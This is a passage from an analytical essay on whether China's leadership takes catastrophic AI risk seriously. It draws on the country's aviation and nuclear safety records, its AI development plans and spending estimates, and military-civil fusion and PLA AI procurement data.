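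Boeing calculated that by 2007 the accident rate of Chinese carriers had improved roughly tenfold since the mid-1990s. No Chinese jetliner had crashed for nearly three years by then, although luck may have played a part over such a short period. In *Aviation Safety*, Arnold Barnett, a management professor at MIT, later compared deaths per passenger boarding around the world and found "exceptionally strong safety achievements in China" between 2008 and 2017. According to MIT News' *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever*, the safest group of countries, which included China, the United States, the European Union and Japan, had one death per 33.1 million boardings, compared with one per 7.4 million in the middle group and one per 1.2 million in the most dangerous. Barnett said that China did well even within the safest group.

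The openness had limits. In March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737 dived into a hillside, killing all 132 people aboard. The Chinese regulator later cited national security in rejecting a request for information about the investigation, according to AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns*. Much of what the public knows comes from American investigators who helped with the inquiry. Their data came out in May 2026 under a freedom of information request. Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026) reports that somebody had moved the fuel switches in flight, cutting off the engines. A former investigator told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the plane's movements pointed to an intentional act.

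One probable murder-suicide doesn't undo the improvement in maintenance and training, and China stayed in the safest group of countries for 2018 to 2022. But China has not published a full account of how somebody in the cockpit brought down the airliner, which airlines elsewhere could use. Not publishing it fits the habit Drexel and Kelley describe, even though aviation had done more than any other Chinese industry to give that habit up.

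### Gene editing and nuclear power

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had made the first gene-edited babies. Drexel and Kelley treat the case as an example of China's full-steam-ahead approach. They say that the scientist received praise at first, that the government changed its mind only after an international outcry, and that later Chinese legislation left loopholes for similar work. The state did act, though late and under foreign pressure. He Jiankui went to prison, and since March 2021 China's Criminal Law has made it an offence to implant a gene-edited human embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the most serious cases.

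Nuclear power is closer to Drexel and Kelley's own analogy. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the Chinese government stopped approving new nuclear plants for more than a year while it inspected existing ones, although it badly wanted the electricity. In a 2019 white paper on nuclear safety, the government reported that no Chinese nuclear power plant had ever had an event at level 2 or above on the international seven-level scale. This record is self-reported, and a minor reactor fault is much easier to hide than an airliner crash, so it deserves less weight than the airline figures.

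### What the safer industries had

In *China's Air Safety Overhaul*, an article for New York University's Marron Institute, Fuller attributes the success in aviation largely to how the leadership set up Yang's job. Yang had clear goals, would lose his post if he missed them, and could close airlines or dismiss ineffective regulators. He also had help and pressure from outside. American authorities could have barred unsafe Chinese carriers from landing in the United States, and the 2008 Beijing Olympics gave him a deadline.

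Two more differences probably mattered. Aviation has a small number of companies that use similar machines, while milk passes through many farms and collecting stations on its way to a factory. Unsafe flying would also have slowed the industry's growth by scaring off passengers and prompting foreign bans, so even leaders who cared only about growth would have had reason to fix the airlines. The airlines' record therefore shows that China can make a fast-growing industry safe, but it is weaker evidence of how much its leaders value safety for its own sake.

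AI shares some of these advantages. Only a few Chinese companies can train the most capable models, and a serious accident could damage the whole industry. But no foreign regulator can stop a Chinese model from operating the way American officials could have turned away a Chinese airliner, and American AI companies have less reason to help Chinese ones than Boeing had to help its customers. The biggest difference is that Chinese aviation regulators could learn from about a dozen deadly crashes, examining the wreckage and trying again after each one, while an AI catastrophe might not allow a second attempt.

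### Applying the record to AI

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a draft from early 2024, Angela Huyue Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, argued that China's AI laws were much more lenient than they looked and served mainly to signal to companies that the state wanted growth. The government makes AI policy, but it also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little desire to regulate them strictly. It can act forcefully when problems arise, but often does so too late to undo the damage easily or cheaply. She saw this pattern in COVID-19 control, the 2021 energy crisis and the crackdown on the property market.

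Zhang feared the same delay with AI. China's 2023 rules on generative AI left out systems that companies use internally or sell to other businesses, and the required security assessments dealt mostly with information control. Some leading Chinese models had not been rigorously tested for dangerous abilities. That was the situation in early 2024, and Beijing has added to the rules since. For example, an official emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Zhang's point about timing would still hold if the rules improved, because it concerns how the government behaves before a danger becomes obvious.

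Zhang cites Drexel and Kelley with approval but concludes that other countries should work with China on AI safety. Drexel and Kelley instead wanted tighter limits on China's access to AI research that it could turn into weapons, and more safety work by American companies and the government. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) lists their essay among arguments that people use to justify abandoning established safety standards in order to race. This is a little unfair to the essay, given its safety proposals, but it fits Drexel's later work better. CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), which he wrote with Caleb Withers, repeats the claim that AI catastrophes are unusually likely to come from China. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) named China's "deficient safety culture, despite the government's regulations" as probably the greatest source of danger, and suggested that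 spreading American AI might do more good than limited safety agreements. By then the complaint was that China's safety culture undermines the government's rules, which is different from saying that the government does not care.

Chinese writers use Chernobyl as a warning too. In *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*, a paper on an AI "Chernobyl", Central Party School student Weng (2025) says that planners should treat an AI escaping human control as a certain threat. He argues that assigning blame afterwards can't undo a disaster on that scale, so he wants physical cut-offs that work like circuit breakers, monthly audits of any model that can write code by itself, and lifelong liability for developers whose systems cause extreme harm. He also suggests that some people in vital fields should live entirely apart from AI so that it can never learn how they think.

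However, Weng treats Chernobyl as a failure of modern technology and does not discuss the Soviet officials who mishandled it. His proposals for openness apply to algorithms, data and the companies that build AI. He does not address the provincial official who learns of an accident and decides not to report it, which Drexel and Kelley consider half the problem. Weng may find this difficult to write about because he is a student at the Party's own school.

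Of the five attitudes, the record in other industries gives most support to the idea that China's leaders care about safety but are unable to act. They repeatedly ordered reforms and sometimes spent heavily on them, and the reforms worked where a strong regulator could see what was going on. Some local officials, such as those who hid the HIV epidemic, seem instead to have known of a danger and not cared. This record doesn't show whether anyone in the Politburo believes that AI could cause a catastrophe, but it suggests that Beijing might learn of a serious AI accident late, even if its leaders took the risk seriously. Drexel and Kelley's proposal that the United States watch for accidents in advanced AI laboratories abroad, and plan for the effects to cross borders, therefore makes sense whatever Chinese leaders believe.

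## Do China's AI targets and spending show a race pursued regardless of danger?

China's best-known AI targets come from the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council issued in July 2017. Western accounts usually quote its last goal, to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also sets goals for law, ethics or safety for each of its three deadlines, according to the full English translation, DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017).

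| Deadline | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law, ethics and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, some technologies leading the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI *anquan* (safety or security) |
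| 2030 | World-leading overall | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, regulations and ethical norms |

The yuan targets are for the size of the industry, not for government spending or how capable a machine should be. The 2020 target meant growing tenfold from an estimated 15.2 billion yuan in 2017, according to Caixin's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017). Sales of self-driving cars and wearable devices would help to meet it.

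In the plan's opening section, the State Council warned that AI might disrupt employment, violate privacy and unsettle both law and international relations. It told officials to "attach great importance to the potential safety risks and challenges". Later it asked for hazard assessments, an early warning mechanism, plans for emergencies and a way of tracing who is responsible when AI does harm. Regulators were to supervise AI from the design of an algorithm to its use, and to evaluate how risky, uncertain and interpretable systems were. (Interpretability, or how far people can work out why a system behaves as it does, is also a main topic in research on keeping advanced AI under control.)

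Most of these passages concern harms well short of catastrophe. The State Council wanted officials to focus on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. It came closest to discussing loss of control when it called for international study of "robot alienation". It did not explain the phrase, which may refer to machines that depart from their makers' purposes. It also wanted laws that would "promote the development of AI", so it expected regulation to serve growth.

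Only the industrial goals had numbers, such as growing the industry past 150 billion yuan, so officials could more easily show that they had met those goals than that the ethical norms were good enough. By 2025 China had only partly met its safety goals for that year. It had binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, but the assessments they required dealt mostly with political content, and the leadership had put off a general AI law.

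The year after the plan came out, the computer scientist Tan raised graver dangers in a lecture to the Standing Committee of China's legislature (*Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, 2018). He described a "devil camp" who thought AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons and a possible cause of a third world war, and an "angel camp" of enthusiasts. He sided fully with neither. Senior Chinese officials had therefore heard the idea that AI could be catastrophic by 2018, though it is unclear what they made of it.

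### Signals to ministries and mayors

China's leadership uses plans like the 2017 AI plan to tell officials what it wants, and leaves them to find much of the money. The State Council set up an office in the science ministry to carry out the plan and asked for yearly assessments, but it set no overall budget. It expected the market to provide most of the funding, with public money guiding the investment.

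In December 2017 the industry ministry followed with its own action plan for 2018 to 2020, which had more concrete measures of progress, according to DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* (2018). Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that the big technology companies had invested heavily in AI long before the state set any targets.

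In *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, Singer (2025) wrote that Beijing usually signals what it wants, and local governments and private investors fill the gaps. Many of their projects fail, but some succeed and the economy grows. This approach worked in the mid-2010s, when a similar campaign, Internet Plus, spread online services through the economy.

A target set in Beijing can cause recklessness that nobody there ordered. In DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes that local governments rushed to build data centres to meet regional and national targets, often without checking whether the local grid could supply them or whether anyone needed them. The current five-year plan is partly an attempt to stop this. The leadership was willing to rein in officials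 who had taken its enthusiasm too far, though it was correcting waste rather than danger.

### Money announced, raised and spent

According to Transformer, Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Earlier, in 2018, US Air Force general VeraLinn Jamieson estimated that spending on AI systems in China would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. Commentators often quoted this figure as government research spending, but Jamieson did not say that the money came from the government or that it was for research.

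In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated what the Chinese government spent on AI research and development in 2018. They started from the finance ministry's figure for all civilian research and development, 436.7 billion yuan (about $63 billion). Using grant descriptions and calls for proposals, they estimated that AI received 1 to 3 per cent of the money for basic research and 3 to 10 per cent of the rest. For military research they could only guess, by applying similar percentages to money that the ministry had not itemised.

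They estimated the total at $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion, with very low certainty. They were more confident that China was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research, and they put its spending on the same order of magnitude as the US government's.

Acharya and Arnold also explained why so many estimates were far higher. China has "guidance funds", in which a government body puts up a little capital, asks companies and other investors for much more, and invests the total in businesses. They found 48 funds that might plausibly invest in AI, with announced targets of $628 billion. Chinese guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of what they had announced, so these 48 probably held at most $209 billion. If they invested a fifth of that each year, which would have been unusually fast, they would have spent about $40 billion in 2018. Most of it would have gone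 to other technologies, leaving $2 billion to $8 billion for AI businesses, and even that range rested on generous assumptions.

*A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures* (Colvin, Babou and colleagues, 2019), a separate study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, reached a similar view. Chinese governments had announced large sums, but it was unclear how much they were spending or who was providing the money.

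These estimates are now out of date, and more recent figures are no easier to add up. Those in the table come from *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to Congress by Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution; from the technology analyst Paul Triolo in the DigiChina collection; and from Singer.

| Amount | What it counts | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| $138 billion | A national venture capital fund for several technologies, with robots and other physical AI among its main targets | Announced |
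| 3.63 trillion yuan | Bank loans to small and medium-sized technology firms of every kind, at the end of 2025 | Lent, to be repaid |
| Over $53 billion | Investment in AI by the company Alibaba over three years | Planned |
| $4.7 billion | Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups in the second quarter of 2025 | Raised |

Chan gave no total for state spending on AI. In *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), the security company Recorded Future judged that Chinese government funding for AI probably exceeded US federal and state funding, while private investment was far larger in the United States. State support is therefore substantial, but it has not made up for the shortage of private money. The $4.7 billion in the table was the lowest quarterly figure in a decade, and Singer expected local government debt to limit how much the state could add. Alibaba's plan comes to about $18 billion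 a year, less than a quarter of what Microsoft spent on AI in 2025.

China's work on computer chips is the part of its AI effort that most resembles a crash programme. Chan compared the drive to make advanced chips without foreign suppliers to the Manhattan Project. The drive sped up sharply after Washington restricted sales to China. A government that had just learned how easily a rival could cut off its chips would want to make its own, whether or not it feared superhuman AI. But the chips would also let Chinese companies train much larger models, which would make it easier to race for superhuman AI later.

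### AI Plus and the current five-year plan

The newest numerical targets are in the AI Plus programme. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) called for the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. The programme covers science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation.

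The State Council did not define the penetration rate, so it is unclear what these are percentages of. Its examples of smart devices include phones, computers, cars, home appliances and wearables with AI in them, and people could meet much of the target just by replacing their phones. The targets measure adoption, so a country could reach 90 per cent using only the AI of 2025. A superhuman system used almost entirely within the laboratory that built it would barely raise the rate.

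The State Council included a section on *anquan* here too. It told officials to prevent risks from "black-box" models (ones whose workings people can't inspect), false output and biased algorithms, and to set up systems for monitoring AI, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. The 2017 plan had set deadlines for its safety goals, but this section gave no numbers or dates. Officials were just as vague about safety when they applied AI Plus to factories. They promised to select 1,000 companies as examples for others, but on safety governance they promised only to "comprehensively enhance" it, according to CSET's translation of their instructions, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*.

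AI is much more prominent in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, released in March 2026, than in the one before. Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions, up from six. Yet *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, called the government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" given how well Chinese models were doing. These descriptions can both be right, since most of the plan's AI passages are about using the technology in other industries.

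The draft went further in one passage, which called on China to "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The writer Johanna Costigan played this down in the DigiChina collection. She translated the Chinese term as "general-purpose" AI and noted that the government's 2026 work report left it out, which suggests a goal for later years. Her point about timing is fair, but her point about translation is weak because Xinhua's English version uses "artificial general intelligence". Triolo also noted that the plan calls for exploring very large computing clusters, which companies need to train the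 most advanced models.

The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* makes "ensuring both development and security" a core principle and instructs officials to prepare for worst cases, according to EUCLERA's full translation. Both apply to the whole economy, not to AI in particular. A more specific commitment is to "trigger-based regulation", which Angela Huyue Zhang explained in the DigiChina collection as letting a new technology go ahead and stepping in quickly once a concrete risk appears. The term comes from a chapter on industries such as electric vehicles and robotics, but Zhang wrote that the government has treated generative AI similarly.

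Regulators can reasonably wait and see with a chatbot that gives bad financial advice, but if AI helps someone engineer a pandemic, they may not act until the catastrophe has happened. This commitment to wait and see is therefore better evidence that Beijing is careless than the goal of leading the world by 2030, although officials could adopt it for robots and cars without having thought about catastrophe.

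### Whether Beijing wants superhuman AI

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology, much as they used computers and the internet, to speed up manufacturing, drug discovery, education and government services, and that their goal "is not to achieve AGI". His testimony and an earlier Brookings article, *China is running multiple AI races*, describe contests to make models cheaper to run, get people to adopt them and build them into physical machines. On a 2026 Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?*, he called the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take AI very seriously without organising everything around AGI.

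The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* similarly concluded from the five-year plan that Beijing prioritizes broad use of AI over an exclusive focus on the frontier. Osaji (2026) also argued in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that China hopes to dominate through cheap models that other countries will adopt.

*To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024), published on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, The Strategist, instead describes Xi Jinping as frustrated by slow progress and wanting disruptive breakthroughs rather than small improvements. He told a Politburo study session in January 2024 that China should break away from its old model of growth, and in June he wrote that AI would profoundly affect "the progress of human civilization". According to the article, he hopes AI will rescue the economy, transform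 the army and put China at the top of the world order, but the Party's own wish for control holds him back, through censorship, data laws and fear of unrest if machines take people's jobs.

Only the article's headline refers to AI that improves itself at a runaway pace. The evidence in the article shows that Xi has very large hopes for AI, but those could be hopes for AI that runs factories and designs drugs. The word "controlled" refers to the Party's control over society. The article describes a leadership so anxious about disruption that it is an odd source for the claim that China will race regardless of the danger.

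Chan's account has gaps too. He attributed China's priorities partly to necessity, because American export controls and a shortage of capital have kept Chinese companies from buying as much computing power as their rivals. If they could get enough chips, the government might become more interested in AGI. Tan told legislators in 2018 that human-level machine intelligence was the "grand ultimate goal" of AI research, but warned that unrealistic targets had caused past slumps. Beijing may likewise be setting modest targets while keeping that long-term goal. Public plans would also leave out a secret programme, though one on the American scale would need so many chips and so much electricity that it would be hard to hide.

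Chinese companies also have their own aims, and Chan acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI. Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* (2026) reports that, by some estimates, the best Chinese models are only three to six months behind American ones and gaining. If American companies build something that nobody can control, a Chinese company might build something similar within half a year, even without a State Council target. R. David Edelman of MIT agreed with Chan on the podcast that China is mainly chasing applications, but added that the idea of a race is more deeply built into policy in China than in the United States.

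The dispute matters less than it may seem to the question of whether China dismisses catastrophic risk. A leader who considers AI a harmless tool would set an adoption target, but so would one who feared superhuman AI and wanted only the economic benefits of ordinary AI. The 2030 goal is equally weak evidence, because a government that fears falling behind is as likely to set such a goal as one that sees no danger. Stronger evidence would be Beijing setting a date for building AGI with no safety conditions, or dropping an existing safety requirement because it was delaying a target.

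If Chan is right, that also partly supports people who call China dismissive. Officials who don't expect superhuman AI soon have little reason to race towards it, but they also have little reason to fear it or prepare for it. That would be close to disbelief, though about when such a machine might arrive rather than whether it would be dangerous. Chan's account may also be out of date, since the testimony was in April 2026 and by November the Party's theory journal was warning readers about an intelligence explosion.

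### The dangers of spreading AI quickly

Adoption has risks of its own, some catastrophic. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, an opinion piece for Transformer, Singer argued that AI Plus might succeed too well, because if AI takes graduates' jobs faster than new ones appear, the Party will face many educated and angry young people. The standards body TC260 has gathered experts to study such problems, including people's emotional dependence on AI companions. They have also considered whether terrorists could misuse open-weight models and whether AI could help novices make biological weapons.

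The State Council promotes open-source AI as part of AI Plus, and most leading Chinese companies release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. This makes their products cheap and popular, but a company that discovers a dangerous ability in a published model can't take back the copies. Chan told Congress that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and other investigators had found Chinese models less resistant than American ones to "jailbreaks", tricks that get round a model's safeguards. So the open-source strategy, which makes China look less interested in superhuman AI, may make misuse more likely. Chinese leaders have commercial and diplomatic reasons for the strategy, and Chorzempa noted that the American government's AI plan also favours open models despite the risks.

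Widespread use could also lead to a loss of control without any superhuman machine. Under AI Plus, the State Council wants AI to help run industrial systems and city services and to help direct disaster relief. Once a city depends on thousands of agents for power, traffic and emergency calls, switching them off when they misbehave may do more immediate harm than leaving them on. Officials would then put off the shutdown, and each year of further dependence would make it harder. Singer expected the shortage of investment to keep AI Plus well below its targets, which would at least give officials more time to build the monitoring and emergency systems the State Council has asked for.

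## What does military-civil fusion show about China's attitude to AI risk?

China's leaders began trying to join their civilian and military industries decades before AI mattered to either. According to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's CSET, Deng Xiaoping introduced "civil-military integration" (军民结合) in 1978. Deng encouraged state arms companies to make goods for civilians, to help the economy and make the companies more efficient. Hu Jintao, a later president, introduced the term "military-civil fusion" (军民融合) in 2007. Xi Jinping wants the civilian and military sectors to help each other, with private companies and universities also strengthening the armed forces.

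Leaders kept returning to military-civil fusion because earlier attempts had disappointed them. A few state-owned conglomerates dominated defence work, and private companies struggled to raise the money to compete. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai wrote in CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that some top commanders apparently still bought from the conglomerates out of familiarity or corruption, even when private companies may have had something better. Kania and Laskai took Xi's forceful speeches about fusion as a sign that he found reform too slow.

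*The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (Kania 2023), testimony to a US government commission on China, describes how Xi raised the status of military-civil fusion in stages. In 2016 the Party, the State Council and the military leadership jointly called for the economy to support defence and be protected by it. In 2017 Xi became director of a new central commission on fusion, and the Party wrote the policy into its constitution. A strategy outline followed in 2018, though Beijing has never published it in full. Provinces and some cities set up similar commissions of their own.

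Military-civil fusion can help a small company, such as one that makes navigation software for drones, do military work in several ways. Since 2015, the company has been able to read about the army's needs on a procurement website. It must obtain certificates before it can do much military work, but the government has cut the number required from four to three. It might rent space in one of the many industrial parks for fusion and raise money from a fund that a province set up for such firms. It could also enter contests, such as the army's annual one for unmanned ground vehicles, which began in 2016, or one sponsored by the PLA Rocket Force on recognising objects in images, which could help with automatic targeting. A military office for fast purchases, which opened in Shenzhen in 2017 and resembles the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, might then order a prototype.

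Military-civil fusion has had less money behind it than was announced, as with China's other state-backed funds. Kania and Laskai counted more than 35 investment funds for fusion since 2015, with expected capital of over $68.5 billion. But some funds apparently did not spend all they had raised, and some may have sent money back to the state arms companies whose dominance the policy was meant to weaken.

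Chinese officials have used the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public in recent years. McFaul and colleagues were unsure why but thought the aims had not changed. The five-year plan that began in 2021 promised to deepen "military-civil" collaboration in science and technology, including AI. Xi has also spoken of an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", including at a meeting with military delegates in March 2023. Someone who searched recent Chinese documents only for "military-civil fusion" might wrongly conclude that Beijing had dropped the policy.

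### The American reading

Between 2019 and 2021 American officials often described fusion as if it had already succeeded. Quartz reported that Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, said in a September 2019 speech that Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had "no meaningful ability" to refuse a request from the Party, though he allowed that such help might not be routine. A month later Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Axios that officials and members of Congress were now saying that "all Chinese companies are part of China's military-civil fusion complex" (*The Chinese national security threat is bigger than Huawei*, 2019).

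At a March 2020 press briefing, which appears in the U.S. State Department's *The PRC's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2020), a senior official said that Chinese partners in joint ventures were "required under penalty of law to share useful technologies with the PLA". The official added that under fusion the Party was determined to be the first to turn AI into a weapon. Vice President Mike Pence and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo both said that Chinese companies in general were legally required to share technology with the PLA.

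When a reporter asked whether Huawei belonged to the army, the official said the company probably had no commander with a platoon, but cited China's national security and national intelligence laws. The official said that together these laws oblige every person and company to help the security and intelligence services on request. That is a serious power, but the example supported only the claim that a company must hand over a customer's data to a spy agency, not that it must give the army each useful invention.

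American officials were combining three claims: that the Party could force almost any company to hand over a technology it wanted badly enough, that Chinese law already required companies to share technology with the army, and that companies routinely did so. The first is widely accepted, including by people who reject the other two.

The U.S. State Department's *What is Military-Civil Fusion (MCF)?* also described theft of foreign research as one way Beijing carries out fusion. In May 2020 President Trump restricted visas for students and researchers from universities with links to the policy. His order defined fusion as actions to acquire and divert foreign technology. Kania and Laskai thought this had little to do with the policy's main purpose of connecting Chinese companies with the army.

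### Four myths

Kania and Laskai sorted American misunderstandings of fusion into four myths. The first was that fusion was new and Xi's own idea, when in fact it had a long history under Deng and Hu. The second was that it had already given China a clear military advantage. Kania and Laskai replied that the policy was in its early stages and that America had a much better record of turning research into weapons. Chinese specialists likewise regarded the United States as the country with the highest level of fusion, and used the same Chinese term for the American version.

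The third myth was that companies have a legal duty to take part in fusion. Kania and Laskai found no Chinese law that requires it. The investor Peter Thiel had said that an amendment to China's constitution required all research to be shared with the army. He seems to have been thinking of the 2017 change to the Party's constitution, which binds Party members and only lists fusion as one of seven strategies. The legislature put a law to promote fusion on its agenda in 2012, and a draft appeared in 2018. By 2023 it had still not passed, according to Kania, and Chinese experts complained that the lack of clear rules, including on who would own an invention, was holding the policy back.

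Other laws do contain broad duties to protect national security, and Kania and Laskai conceded that officials could stretch them, or simply use threats, but they doubted that threats would work in general. Companies resist even the civilian authorities. When the Cyberspace Administration of China asked the taxi company Didi for data on its users, Didi first held back, then supplied it as paper printouts, which were much harder to use. Tencent and Alibaba initially refused the central bank's request for data for credit scores. Threats are also a poor way to build a complicated weapon, which has tens of thousands of parts from thousands of suppliers, because an army can't bully all those suppliers into working together well for ten years.

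This argument is weaker for AI than for fighter aircraft, because a trained model is a set of files. An official who seized one would need chips and engineers to run it, but not thousands of willing suppliers. Often there would be no need to seize anything, because most leading Chinese companies release open-weight models, which the PLA or any other army can use without the developer's consent. Whether a Chinese company has a duty to share such models with the PLA therefore hardly matters.

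Chinese experts estimated that only 2 per cent of private high-tech companies did defence work in 2019, mostly in supporting roles, up from less than 1 per cent in 2010. This contradicts the fourth myth, that nearly every Chinese company already took part. About 1,000 private companies held the certificate for research and production of advanced weapons in 2016. Companies with foreign investors could not get the necessary licences unless officials made an exception, which kept many of China's best-known technology firms from participating fully. Many firms also found civilian customers more profitable and worried about losing foreign ones.

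Kania and Laskai noted that Baidu had reportedly worked with a state defence company on AI for command and control, and they suspected that Huawei did more for the army than it admitted. In a shorter article the following week, CNAS (2021) called American concerns "legitimate", because Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military. They objected to treating every company alike, and gave the example of the Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok. The administration described TikTok as an active participant in fusion but offered scant evidence that it harmed national security.

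Comparisons with the United States also have limits. In congressional commission testimony, Weinstein (2021) called the American and Chinese systems "inherently different" and advised Washington to manage particular threats rather than try to change China. An American company can fight a government demand in court and complain to the press, while a Chinese company can usually only delay complying.

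The stronger claims continued after the corrections. In 2024, for example, the Hudson Institute said that private Chinese companies' AI automatically belongs to the armed forces.

### Incomplete but important

By April 2023 Kania was putting more weight on what the policy might achieve. She told the commission it was a "consequential" part of Beijing's effort to catch up with and overtake the United States, and would probably be larger than comparable American programmes. She also repeated that it was incomplete and would probably never produce the seamless system the Party wanted.

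The policy had worked best in newer industries, where the state arms companies were less entrenched. Drones were her clearest example. Both sides in Ukraine were using Chinese drones, many of them sold as consumer products, and the PLA command opposite Taiwan had reportedly trained for urban combat with a small, toy-like ground robot from the drone maker DJI. Other companies sold the army war games, satellite analysis and software to help commanders make decisions.

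Kania warned against judging the policy only by how many companies took part, since a few good suppliers can matter more than many poor ones. She also expected waste and corruption. Local officials label all sorts of projects "fusion" when Beijing makes fusion a priority, just as they rushed to build unneeded data centres to meet AI targets. More recently, Major Jonathon Lee (2025) concluded in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* that fusion had sped up the PLA's modernisation.

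### What the army's contracts show

McFaul and colleagues at CSET tried to find out who supplies AI to the PLA. They collected 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts from January 2023 to December 2024. They searched for the notices with Chinese keywords and a language model, and people settled the cases where the two methods gave different results. Of the 1,560 organisations named as winners, the team looked up the 338 that had won at least two contracts, counting subsidiaries with their parent companies.

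These suppliers were state-owned companies, research institutions (mostly universities) or "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, and most are small.

| Supplier | Number with two or more contracts | Contracts won | Stated value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 (12%) | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
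| Nontraditional vendors | 243 (72%) | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 (16%) | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

(The figure of about 410 is an estimate from the state companies' total and average contract values, allowing for the 21 per cent of their contracts that gave no value.)

Newer companies won nearly half of the contracts but only about a quarter of the money, while 40 state-owned companies took more than 60 per cent. China Electronics Technology Group, which makes radars and command systems, won 90 contracts, more than any other state company. Eleven of the fifteen most frequent winners were state companies or research institutions with long-standing defence ties. Only one nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won as many as 20 contracts, including ones for a speech translation system and decision-support software.

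Sichuan Tengden's sale of a medium-sized combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force was a sharper break with the past. A former designer of fighter aircraft founded the company in 2016, and the Rocket Force has flown the drone on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues described the sale as one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapon system.

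Some of the universities were not obvious military partners. The "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to the arms industry, won 114 contracts between them. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua seven. East China Normal University won five, though the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which rates Chinese universities on their defence links, had classed it as low risk. One of the university's projects was software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

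The 2 per cent estimate and the CSET figures can both be true because they measure different things. The first is the share of China's private high-tech companies that do any defence work, and the second is the share of the army's regular AI suppliers that are newer companies. The PLA could buy most of its small AI projects from private firms even if 98 per cent of private high-tech firms never sold it anything. Both sets of figures show that state companies still get the largest jobs, but they differ on how open the market has become. Kania and Laskai described barriers that kept most private firms out, whereas nontraditional vendors in the CSET data won 61 per cent of the contracts they were known to have bid for, about the same as state companies. That comparison is shaky, because each notice lists at most three bidders and companies that could not get a licence never appear.

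The sample has bigger gaps. It excludes secret contracts, which presumably cover the most sensitive work. Contracts with a stated value totalled $535.5 million over two years, a tiny fraction of a defence budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. McFaul and colleagues also defined AI broadly, including virtual reality, data processing and hardware that might run AI, so some of the purchases have little to do with advanced models. Ownership can also be misleading. For example, iFlytek Digital belonged to the large AI company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek executives became its main owners.

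With those limits, the data contradict both the claim that every Chinese AI company works for the army and the claim that fusion is only a slogan. They also include contracts, rarely mentioned in arguments about fusion, in which someone in the PLA paid to find out whether military AI could be trusted. Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract for a tool to analyse uncertainty in systems that learn by trial and error, along with an environment for checking them. McFaul and colleagues thought it was probably for testing how robust certain systems are. Tsinghua won a contract for software that generates false targets for drones, which may help the army find out when its targeting fails. Shanghai Jiao Tong won one for research on controlling a neural network that makes decisions.

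### "Intelligentised" warfare and its doubters

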